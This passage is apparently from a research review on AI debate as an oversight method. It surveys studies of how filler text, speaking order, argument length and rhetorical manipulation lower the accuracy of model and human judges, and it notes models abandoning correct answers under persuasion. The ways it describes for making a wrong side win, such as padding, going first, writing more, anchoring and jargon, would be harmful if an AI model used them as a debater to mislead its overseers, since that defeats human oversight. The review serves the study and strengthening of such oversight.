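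### Length without distraction

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (October 2025) provides the strongest evidence that long inputs reduce accuracy even when models can retrieve everything they need. The researchers took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the information and the question. The tasks were adding three numbers from a list of 50, school mathematics, programming, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They also asked the models to copy out each problem word for word, to check that the models could still retrieve it. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, but its accuracy on the test fell by 24.2%.

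Essays can distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces and then masked the filler completely. Masked tokens keep their places in the sequence, but the model cannot read them, so it processes the same words as in a short prompt, but farther apart. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Task | Accuracy without filler | 3,750 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
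|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adding numbers | 97.0% | −11.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 86.1% | −1.7 | −19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 62.8% | −11.3 | −21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Programming | 57.3% | −5.5 | −50.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Adding numbers | 66.0% | −5.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 64.5% | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 53.8% | −4.7 | −11.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Programming | 34.8% | −7.3 | −7.9 |

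MMLU comes closest to a test of known questions, because answering it depends mostly on facts learned in training. Llama's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 51.5% with 3,750 masked tokens, although it had nothing extra to read. If Llama either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options, it knew about 50% of the answers but could use only about 35% with the masked tokens. It therefore lost roughly three in ten of the answers it had known. Guessing again on the questions it didn't know cannot explain this loss, because that would leave average accuracy unchanged.

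The layout of the prompt may explain part of the loss. The description of each problem came before the gap and the question came after it, whereas a debate judge can find the whole problem in one place. But when the researchers put 30,000 blank spaces in front of the complete problem, accuracy still fell by as much as 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

Two of the three commercial models were much steadier. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU and Gemini 2.0 lost 4. On mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. The published figures also show Claude losing 68 points on MMLU, but Claude's figures are identical on two unrelated tasks, so this result needs checking. The researchers masked tokens only in the two small open models, so only those tests separated the effect of length from every kind of distraction. They link the problem to models learning in training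 to favour some positions in a text over others.

Shortening the prompt helped. With 26,250 tokens of irrelevant essays in the prompt, Mistral solved 35.5% of the mathematics problems, and 66.7% when it first copied out the relevant information and then worked only from the copy. A judge that needs nothing from a debate would copy only the question, so it would in effect be answering the question directly.

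### Padding and the number of items

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, found that length mattered much less than the number of items a model had to process. They gave 16 models tasks such as counting the positive reviews in a list of film reviews. Every model had handled each item correctly on its own, so the errors had to come from handling many items together. Success rates fell gradually at first, dropped noticeably above 200 items and were below 20% for every model at 2,000.

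A longer list contains more items and more text. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers ran tests with 12 of the models in which they added the same few sentences about green grass and a blue sky to every item, seven times. This increased the average item from 136 to 326 tokens. When the number of items was fixed, success rates stayed about the same. Across all prompts, the correlation with success was −0.61 for the number of items and −0.37 for total length. Among prompts with the same number of items, the correlation between length and success was close to zero.

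This padding was easy to ignore because it repeated itself and was labelled irrelevant, whereas an adviser's paragraph about craters has no such label. Still, the models could handle roughly 19,000 tokens of padding in a list of 100 items.

The two studies can be reconciled. The October 2025 study found its most consistent losses in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while GPT-4o and Gemini mostly tolerated blank padding. The models in the later study failed when they had to make many small judgements and combine them. The claims in a debate correspond to the items in that study. Additional claims make more work for a judge that checks each one, but not for a judge that answers from its own knowledge.

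Filler is harder to ignore when it resembles the relevant text. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) put passages from other questions in front of the passage containing the answer, with total lengths from 256 to 2,048 tokens. On HotpotQA, where the reader must combine facts from several documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5%, with most of the drop occurring by 1,024 tokens. On SQuAD, where a single passage is enough, it fell only from 63.5% to 57.0%. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini lost 24.5 points on HotpotQA and 2.5 on SQuAD. Each set had 200 questions, so its SQuAD loss amounts to five answers.

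Dhara and Sheth offer a simple model of this difference. If a relevant passage of length *s* gets attention in proportion to its share of a text of length *L*, and the answer takes *k* successful steps, the chance of success varies with

(*s*/*L*)ᵏ.

For a 256-token passage in a 2,048-token prompt, the even-attention model gives 1/8 for one step and 1/64 for two. It correctly predicts a larger drop in accuracy on HotpotQA than on SQuAD, but greatly overestimates both drops. At the longest length, GPT-4.1 kept 90% of its original accuracy on SQuAD and 53% on HotpotQA, so it was much better at finding relevant text than a reader who spreads attention evenly.

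In these tests the models had to find the answers in the passages. A similar loss could affect a judge that has to connect a figure in one speech with a false step in another, but is much less likely to affect one that only has to remember which planet is hotter.

### Irrelevant text that pushes answers one way

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, found that irrelevant text pushes errors mostly in one direction, so it does more than add noise. They asked four vision-language models yes-or-no questions about pictures, with and without an unrelated sentence of 13 to 30 words from Wikipedia. The sentence usually made the models more likely to answer "no". The effect tended to be stronger when a short line introduced the sentence as a caption that might relate to the image. On one benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 42% of its answers with this line and 4% without it.

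The researchers measured each answer by its margin,

*m* = log P(yes) − log P(no).

The margin with the irrelevant text, *m*₁, was close to a linear function of the margin without it, *m*₀:

*m*₁ ≈ *am*₀ + *b*.

The factor *a* was usually below 1, so the text weakened the model's original preference, and *b* was usually negative, so the text also pushed the model towards "no". For LLaVA-1.5 on questions about whether an object was in the picture, *a* was about 0.55 and *b* about −1.05. With these values, a "yes" stays a "yes" only if *m*₀ is above 1.05/0.55 ≈ 1.9, meaning the model was at least 87% sure before it saw the text. In all four models, flips became rarer as margins grew. This suggests that irrelevant text mainly changes answers that a judge is unsure of, and that known answers should be safer.

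Longer irrelevant text did not change more answers within this narrow range of lengths. In further tests with LLaVA-1.5, short, medium and long texts placed before the question changed 4.1%, 3.7% and 4.2% of answers. Position mattered far more, as text placed after the question changed 16.5%. The line suggesting a link to the image changed 13.5% of answers even without the unrelated sentence after it, and a neutral introductory line alone changed 6.7%. With the unrelated sentence added, the neutral line changed 14.5% of answers, nearly as many as the line suggesting a link, so the effect did not depend on the suggestion of relevance.

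A shift towards "no" is a shift in criterion, like the one Cai and colleagues found when they gave judges empty or mismatched explanations. It could make a judge reject correct solutions if its task is to accept or reject a single solution. In a debate, the judge chooses between two named answers, so it cannot simply say "no". On multiple-choice tests, Wang and colleagues found that irrelevant text lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points.

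Text that doesn't argue for any answer can also make text-only models change right answers to wrong ones. In Hu and Qu's study, neutral lines overturned more right answers than a request to double-check did. But the neutral lines included reminders to review the question, which may have suggested that something was wrong.

### More rounds of debate

Real debate transcripts are much shorter than most of the prompts in these studies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* capped its transcripts at 900 words, or about 1,200 tokens. Kenton and colleagues asked advisers to write at most 150 words per turn, which also comes to 900 words for two debaters over three rounds. Carro and colleagues' debates were at most 600 words long. The masked filler in the October 2025 study was between 3 and 25 times as long as a 900-word debate. Dhara and Sheth's prompts are about as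 long as a real debate, but they test a different task.

Researchers can measure the effect of longer debates directly by varying the number of rounds. The 2024 debates about hidden stories ran for up to six rounds on 400 questions. The judges did best after one or two rounds. After the second round, weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. Because the judges could not read the stories, a fall in accuracy means that they gained less from the debate, not that they lost answers they had known.

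The same researchers found the opposite pattern in consultancy, where judges became more accurate as rounds were added. If length alone lowered accuracy, it should have done so there too. Both right and wrong consultants became less persuasive over time, and the researchers suggest that judges deferred less once they had asked more questions.

Kenton and colleagues compared one round with three in both debate and consultancy and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. In some of their tasks, the judge had the same information as the advisers, so it could have gotten questions wrong that it would have answered correctly alone. Tripling the transcript from about 300 words to about 900 did no detectable harm on average, but small losses could have gone unnoticed, and new errors could have been offset by corrections.

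Even a clear decline in the judge's accuracy over several rounds would not prove that length was the cause. Going from two rounds to four doubles the number of words, but it also doubles the number of claims to check, gives each side more chances to rebut the other, and repeats both proposed answers. The judge may have been overloaded, been convinced by a late argument, or accepted an answer because it had read it four times.

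Later rounds can also change the quality of the arguments. In the story debates, advisers defending the true answer often repeated quotations instead of finding new ones. The researchers think better quotations would prevent the decline. Yet when GPT-4-Turbo rated draft arguments, those for the true answer became more convincing in later rounds and those for the false answer less so. The later rounds apparently contained helpful material that weaker judges did not use.

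### Longer speeches

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, varied the length of speeches in single-round debates. They used five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and questions designed to expose common misconceptions. In each debate, one copy of a model explained the true answer neutrally, another argued forcefully for a false one, and a third judged. Both speakers had the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 words.

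The researchers weighted the judge's errors by its confidence. If *cᵢ* is the judge's confidence in verdict *i*, and *wᵢ* is 1 when the verdict is wrong and 0 when it is right, their score is

Σ*wᵢcᵢ* / Σ*cᵢ*.

A judge that gets 20 of 100 verdicts wrong scores 20% if it is equally confident in all of them, but 11% if it is half as confident in the wrong ones as in the right ones. The score can therefore improve even when the judge makes just as many errors.

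Most of the judges did best when speeches were limited to 90 to 120 words. Confident errors were more common with shorter limits. With longer limits, they rose slightly at 300 words for a small Llama model and Granite 3.2, and Mistral 7B also got worse again, but Phi-4 still made few.

The researchers suggest that 30 to 60 words is too little to explain why an answer is true, whereas more than 200 may overwhelm the judge with rhetoric. Only the second problem would be overload. The longer limits also gave the false side room for more arguments. Although the limits were equal, the neutral speaker was told to be concise, so the persuasive speaker may have written more, and a preference for the longer side could have contributed to the judges' errors. Because the experiment did not test the judges alone, it cannot show how many of those errors were harmful flips.

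### Longer arguments against right answers

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models give up right answers. Seven models wrote arguments of one, three, five and ten sentences for the wrong options in 2,052 MMLU questions. Each model then answered each question in a new session. If it was right, it read one of its own arguments for a wrong option, without being told the source, and answered again. The table shows the results.

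| Model | 1 sentence | 3 sentences | 5 sentences | 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.6% | 69.6% | 76.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.4% | 61.6% | 62.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.3% | 36.0% | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.1% | 24.0% | 23.3% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.4% | 24.3% | 23.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 19.1% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 15.7% |
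| Average | 48.4% | 47.3% | 48.5% | 50.2% |

A one-sentence argument caused almost as many flips as a ten-sentence one. The longer argument raised the average flip rate by less than 2 points, with clear increases only in the two smaller Qwen models. The three most stable models flipped slightly less often after longer arguments, but those declines were within the margin of error. By comparison, telling the models that they had written the argument in an earlier session raised the average flip rate by 7 points.

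The models ran without extended reasoning and had to answer correctly only once to qualify, so some of the flips may be ordinary variation in their answers. This affects the overall rates more than the comparison between lengths. The comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content, because a ten-sentence argument usually gives more reasons than a one-sentence argument. In the two smaller Qwen models, the extra reasons could account for the whole increase. Ten sentences is also short compared with the texts in the filler experiments.

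Kim and Khashabi had found a more general effect, in which models accepted fewer wrong challenges when the challenges gave only half the reasoning. Half an argument may stop before its decisive step, whereas Nikeghbal and colleagues' one-sentence arguments were complete. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) also reports that performance fell as arguments from wrong peers grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, but there too the longer texts contained more argument, and the size of the effect varied with the task.

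### Replies that judges overlook

A judge can reach the wrong answer even when a short transcript contains the point it needs. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had decided wrongly on tasks with no hidden text. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge did not use that point.

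The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the wrong debater exploited this. The researchers blamed inattention in only two, where the wrong debater had drawn the judge's attention to an incomplete part of the question. The errors in the logic debates are not clear cases of inattention either, because the judge may have noticed the decisive points but failed to understand them.

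The best evidence on human judges comes from the 2024 story debates. The researchers examined all 161 wrong verdicts that the judges gave in the main experiment and recorded what had contributed to each. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts that each cause affected, and one verdict could have several causes.

| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of evidence for the true answer | 67% | 13% |
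| Inadequate response to the opponent | 26% | – |
| Judge misread the text or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Debate hard to follow, even for an attentive judge | 9% | 1% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a wrong consultant | – | 74% |

Judges were wrong in only 12% of debates, so inattention contributed to wrong verdicts in about 3% of all debates, and confusing debates contributed in about 1%. These judges could not read the stories, so if they missed a quotation, they had no other way of getting that evidence. A judge that already knows the answer can miss the same quotation and still be right. The 25% therefore measures how often inattention contributes to errors when judges depend on the transcript, and it probably overstates the danger on questions whose answers the judge already knows.

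Of the 16 judges who completed a survey, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge and 38% saw no difference. Three quarters found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. In one preliminary experiment, the researchers compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350, producing debates of roughly 600 and 2,000 words. They report that accuracy in debates without judge participation stayed between 86% and 92% across all their experiments with people, even though the questions and models changed. People working carefully seem to cope well with debates of these lengths.

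### Distraction and weak arguments

Limited attention could do more harm when the argument is bad. In 1976 the psychologists Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock published two experiments in which students listened to a persuasive message while keeping track of flashes on a screen. Distraction made students agree more with messages that used weak arguments and less with messages that used strong ones.

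According to the researchers, this happens because listeners normally think of objections to a weak argument and supporting points for a strong one, and distraction reduces both. Suppose undistracted listeners accept 80% of strong arguments and 20% of weak ones, and distracted listeners accept 60% and 40%. Both groups accept half the arguments overall, so their criterion is the same, but discriminability falls from a *d*′ of 1.7 to 0.5.

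A judge that knows the answer draws its objections from its own knowledge. An attentive judge that reads the argument about sunlight may object that Mercury has almost no atmosphere to hold the heat. If four paragraphs about craters keep it from forming this objection, the argument may persuade it. Such an error requires both the argument and the filler, so it would make little sense to attribute it to only one of them.

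The effect may be weaker in debates than in these experiments. The students could not pause the message, whereas the reader of a transcript can go back over it. A separate task distracted the students, but filler is part of the text itself. The studies described here do not show whether filler has this effect on models, because the filler experiments did not add it to an argument for a wrong answer.

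A model with little room to write out its reasoning may be the closest equivalent of a distracted listener. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) describes experiments that limited the length of a model's reply after someone challenged its answer. On one science test (ARC-Challenge), Qwen3-4B corrected 21.3% of its wrong answers with a limit of 96 tokens and 49.6% with a limit of 1,024. It gave up 3.6% of its right answers in both cases. Across four settings, longer replies raised the correction rate by 6 to 31 percentage points and changed the rate of giving up right answers by −0.4 to +5.2 points.

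Short replies did not make these models give up more right answers, so the models do not seem to have needed time to think of objections. One model, OLMo-2 7B, gave up 19.7% of its right answers when it could write a full reply, and it opened 80% of those replies with a concession. It never changed an answer when the researchers made it choose an option immediately.

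## Preferences for a position or for the longer side

A judge can read a short debate attentively, follow both arguments and still choose wrongly because it favours whoever spoke first or wrote more. In the invented debate about the hottest planet, the adviser defending Mercury spoke first and wrote more, but neither fact has any bearing on which planet is hotter. Such preferences lower average accuracy, even though they might be expected to help the right side as often as the wrong one.

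### Why balancing the order does not cancel the bias

Let *s* be the judge's log-odds for the right answer, the natural logarithm of its odds once it has weighed the arguments. A position bias *b* adds to *s* when the right answer is in the position the judge favours, and subtracts from it when the right answer is in the other position. The judge then chooses the right answer with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s* ± *b*))).

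The table shows the results for a bias of 1.5.

| *s* | Accuracy without bias | Right answer in favoured position | Right answer in other position | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 38% | 65% |
| 2 | 88% | 97% | 62% | 80% |
| 4 | 98% | above 99% | 92% | 96% |

At *s* = 2, the bias lowers accuracy by about 8 percentage points even though each answer comes first equally often. The favourable order can add at most 12 points to an accuracy of 88%, while the unfavourable order can take away many more. At *s* = 4, the loss is only about 2 points. A judge that is purely guessing loses nothing, because its accuracy is already at chance. The bias therefore does the most damage when the judge leans only weakly towards the correct answer.

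Position bias alone should have little effect on questions the judge knows, but an argument for the wrong answer can increase that effect. Suppose a judge starts at *s* = 4 and gives such an argument a likelihood ratio of 7.4, which lowers *s* to 2. The argument reduces accuracy from 98% to 88%, and the bias reduces it further to 80%. Together they lower accuracy by 18 points, whereas the argument alone would lower it by 10 and the bias alone by 2.

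These figures are for a judge that samples its answers according to its odds. If a judge always gives its most likely answer, the bias doesn't change its verdict as long as *s* is larger than *b*. When *s* is positive but smaller than *b*, position decides the verdict, so the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other.

### Averaging verdicts and averaging log-odds

For a judge with *s* = 2 and *b* = 1.5, running every debate in both orders and averaging the accuracy gives 80%. That is a fair measure of how the biased judge performs, and the gap between the two orders, 97% and 62%, reveals the bias. But the average is still below the 88% that the judge would have scored without the bias.

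Averaging the judge's log-odds does recover it, because the bias cancels:

½[(*s* + *b*) + (*s* − *b*)] = *s*.

If the judge gives Venus a probability of 97% in one order and 62% in the other, its log-odds are 3.5 and 0.5. Their average, 2, corresponds to a probability of 88%, and half their difference, 1.5, is the bias. This calculation requires the judge's probabilities and assumes that the bias is equally strong in both orders.

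Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, proposed a method that needs only verdicts. The judge gives a verdict in each order, and the experimenter accepts the verdict if both match and otherwise declares a tie. The judge in the example would be right in both orders about 60% of the time, wrong in both about 1%, and inconsistent about 38%. The accepted verdicts are 98% correct, but settling the ties by coin toss brings overall accuracy back to 80%.

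*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the tie rule with five judge models. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for which people had compared chatbot answers, the rule raised agreement with the human verdicts by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, where one response is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points. Soumik explains that the rule discards correct verdicts on clear-cut cases. The same problem arises in a debate between a right and a wrong answer, since a tie is never the correct verdict.

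With the tie rule alone, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 33% of the MT-Bench comparisons. When the prompt also asked for scores on several criteria and step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, ties fell to 12.5% and agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. In terms of the model, the fuller prompt may have raised *s* relative to *b*.

A verdict can change even when the judge has no bias. An unbiased judge with *s* = 2 will contradict itself 21% of the time if it samples two answers independently. Experimenters therefore need to compare the share of verdicts that change when the order is reversed with the share that change when the judge is asked again in the same order.

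### Early measurements in model judges

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, then asked three models which answer was better. The two answers were usually similar in quality, which made the test sensitive to small preferences for a position.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first position | Favoured the second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
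| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

Part of this preference was apparently for the label "Assistant A" rather than for the position where it usually appeared. When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1 favoured the first position in only 11% of cases and the second in 29%.

The same judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so a test with identical answers can miss a bias that decides close cases. This limitation may also apply to Soumik's more recent study, where the judges could declare ties too. None of the five judges favoured a position by more than 4 percentage points on identical responses, and Soumik concludes that position bias has become negligible. However, some of them still benefited from seeing both orders when the responses differed.

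*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that, in the 2024 debates about hidden stories, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias and people had very little. GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident when swapping the answers reversed its verdict, as the log-odds model predicts, but in a quarter of those cases it was still more than 98% confident. If it was that confident in both orders, its bias must have been at least 3.9 in log-odds, enough to outweigh evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49.

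### Order in debates

Kenton and colleagues found that model judges often had a stronger position bias in debate than in consultancy or direct question answering. One possible reason is that a debate presents the answers in order twice, first as options and then as speeches. One debater's argument always came before the other's in their transcripts, so a judge's preferences for the first option and the first speaker could add up.

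They concluded that choosing the order at random is enough, because running debates in both orders had not changed average accuracy. The log-odds model predicts the same result, because both methods put the right answer first half the time. In the example, both give 80%. Neither method measures what the judge would have scored without the bias, so their matching accuracy does not show that the bias is harmless.

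Listing the answers in a fixed order can make a judge's accuracy misleading. Kenton and colleagues report that whenever the 2024 story experiments used only one order, they listed the right answer first. In the example, a judge that favoured the first position would have scored 97% with that order, 17 points more than in a balanced test. The story experiments used both orders for their main results with model judges.

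*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) tested a task closer to debate, in which models decided disputes after reading arguments from two parties. Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Eight of the models had a statistically significant preference for one position, but this preference did not account for all the changes. Some of the remaining changes may be ordinary instability, and others may come from arguments that work better in one order than the other.

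Reversing a finished transcript tests only how the judge reads it. If the advisers take turns, changing the speaking order can also change what they write. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied groups of one strong and two weak models that spoke in sequence and chose an answer by majority. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, its influence was 21 percentage points greater and the group was more accurate. There was no separate judge, so the advantage must have come through the later speakers. The 2024 story experiments swapped the order of existing debates, whereas Kenton and colleagues generated new debates for the reverse order, so both effects could contribute. They found no significant difference in accuracy between debaters who wrote simultaneously and debaters who took turns, so having the last word did not seem to matter much.

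Gemma-3-4B, a small judge, fell below chance in Carro and colleagues' debates, and its preference for the first speaker only partly explains its loss of accuracy. That preference alone should have made the model more accurate when the true side spoke first, but even then it was right slightly less often than before reading anything. The debates probably also made it less sure of the right answers, so its choices depended more on speaking order.

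### Detective stories and human judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues reported a strong order effect in people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026). They analysed the verdicts of 369 participants on debates about four detective stories, each with a known culprit. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each debater recounted facts that favoured its case, made its accusation, then rebutted its opponent's. The participants had not read the stories. Each judged one debate and received a $0.50 bonus for choosing the right side.

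Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Among the 72 people who judged debates without deliberate manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%.

However, the speaking order was fixed for each story. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so comparing the orders also means comparing different stories. Among the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% on the two where it spoke second. If these differences came only from the stories' difficulty, there would still be a one in six chance that the culprit's accuser spoke first in both of the easiest two. The reported significance of the order effect (*p* < 0.001) does not account for this.

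Other data from the study suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation. On the website that hosts the full stories, 82% and 58% of readers' votes found the culprits in the first pair guilty, compared with 66% and 88% in the second pair. Six language models that judged the unmanipulated debates also did no better on the first pair, choosing the culprit in 5 of 12 verdicts, compared with 8 of 12 on the second. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the readers had more evidence than the participants and the models may have had position biases of their own. People probably did favour the first speaker, but four stories are too few to show by how much.

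If order explained the whole gap between 63% and 41%, *s* would be roughly 0.08 and *b* roughly 0.45. Without the bias, participants would have been right about 52% of the time, almost the same as their actual average. The bias barely lowered their accuracy because they had learned so little from the debates. They also had no prior knowledge of these fictional crimes, so the study does not show whether speaking order makes people abandon answers they know.

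### Four ways of making one side more persuasive

Liu and colleagues designed the experiment mainly to test four rhetorical manipulations. In anchoring, a debater kept returning to one early fact as the reference point for the whole case. In the other three, the debater used logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon, or more words and supporting detail. The researchers applied each manipulation to one side at a time, in two versions per side. Each of the four stories therefore had 16 manipulated debates and one unmanipulated debate, for a total of 68.

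The four types of manipulation, pooled together, shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated shifts were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None of the four was statistically significant on its own, with only 72 to 76 people in each group, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

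The pooled figure is half the estimated difference between manipulating the first speaker and manipulating the second, from a logistic model much like the one above. In the raw data, 66.9% of participants chose the first speaker when that side was manipulated, 49.7% when the second side was, and 70.8% when neither was. The manipulations therefore seem to have helped only the second speaker. This may be chance, since the unmanipulated group was small, or the first speaker's advantage may have left little for rhetoric to add.

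The researchers showed each manipulated debate to six language models before testing it on participants. They kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed away from it, and they regenerated any that failed. The participants played no part in this selection, so it did not guarantee that the manipulations would affect them. But the 8.6-point effect comes from manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and a typical attempt might have a smaller effect.

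Cai and colleagues found that adding more rhetoric to an explanation made no difference to how often models accepted a wrong answer. Their judges assessed one answer at a time, whereas participants here compared two sides. The verbosity manipulation also gave the longer side a second reason with supporting facts, which a sensible judge might count in its favour, so the estimated 11.1 points cannot be attributed to length alone.

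Participants who later identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Recognising the manipulation may have protected them. Alternatively, because they answered the questions about bias after giving their verdict, they may have been readier to call a side biased once they had decided against it. Participants were poor at detecting manipulation. About 55% reported noticing biased behaviour in manipulated debates, and 49% did in debates without manipulation.

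### A preference for length, in either direction

Some early model judges favoured longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and had GPT-4 rephrase each list and insert the new version before the original. This made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

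The 2024 story experiments found a similar preference in debate. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo competed as debaters with target lengths of 100, 200 and 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo judged. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* rated debaters on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and converts a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

*P*(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

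where *d* is the debater's lead over its opponent. This is another log-odds model, in which a bias of 1.5 would be worth about 260 rating points. Ratings rose with the number of words. The researchers attributed this to verbosity bias, but longer arguments also have room for more quotations and better explanations, so some of the rise may have been deserved.

To separate length from quality, Soumik used 50 pairs of responses in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no facts. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The table gives the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer response minus the share on which it chose the shorter. The last column gives the equivalent difference for pairs with identical content in which only one response was formatted with headings, lists and similar markup.

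| Judge | Preference for the longer response | Preference for the formatted response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges preferred the longer response, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one. Claude's score reflects a difference of only six pairs out of 50, so its preference for brevity is less certain than the three judges' preference for length. In a second set of 25 pairs, one response was complete and the other was cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete response at least 88% of the time, so Claude did not simply favour short answers.

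Length and position are easy to confuse in such tests. The longer response came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, and Soumik corrected an earlier analysis that tracked the response's position instead of its length.

Reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, also differ in whether they favor longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on choosing between right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. A model based on DeBERTa, an older language model, chose the right solution 83.7% of the time when it was the verbose one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the right solution was concise. One based on Llama chose correctly 81.2% of the time when the right solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. An adviser that padded its speeches would therefore gain votes from the DeBERTa model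 and lose them from the Llama model.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no verbosity bias in 21 newer judges. On MT-Bench, the largest bias score was 0.010, for GPT-4o mini, and 17 judges scored below 0.005. The researchers warn against generalising beyond their single prompt and way of measuring length, and do not claim that verbosity bias has disappeared. Their scores and Soumik's are on different scales. The kind of comparison may also matter, because a preference for length should decide more verdicts when the two answers have the same content than when one is clearly better.

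### What word limits control

To add verbosity bias to the model, let *L*ᵣ and *L*ᵥ be the lengths of the right and wrong advisers' speeches in hundreds of words, and let *v* be the strength of the judge's preference for length. Its log-odds for the right answer are then

*s* ± *b* + *v*(*L*ᵣ − *L*ᵥ).

Suppose *s* = 2 and *v* = 0.5, and the judge has no position bias. If the Venus adviser writes 100 words and the Mercury adviser 400, the last term is −1.5 and accuracy falls from 88% to 62%. Swapping the order of the speeches does not help, because the Mercury speech is just as long in either position.

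Giving both sides speeches of equal length makes the last term zero for any value of *v*, whether the judge prefers longer or shorter speeches. But the total length, *L*ᵣ + *L*ᵥ, can still lower accuracy by reducing *s*. If two 1,000-word speeches reduced *s* from 2 to 1, accuracy would fall from 88% to 73% even though neither speech was longer than the other.

Debaters with the same word limit can still write different amounts. In the 2024 story debates, each argument had a target of 100 words. The researchers generated several candidates for each argument, rejected those with fewer than 70 or more than 150 words, and shortened overlong ones when too few valid candidates remained. One debater could therefore write twice as much as the other. Consultants could write up to 300 words per argument so that debates and consultancies would have the same overall limit. This made the two procedures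 easier to compare but did not address a judge's preference between two debaters.

In consultancy, verbosity bias cannot work in the usual way, because there is no second speech to compare for length. A long speech may still make the judge more willing to accept the consultant's answer. If this adds *a* to the log-odds of the answer the consultant defends, the judge's log-odds for the right answer are *s* + *a* when the consultant is right and *s* − *a* when the consultant is wrong. If these two cases are equally common, accuracy falls by as much as it would from a position bias of size *a*. But this effect is a shift in the criterion for accepting advice and should be classed with deference, since the judge treats the length of the speech as a sign that the consultant is right.

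## Experiments that separate the causes

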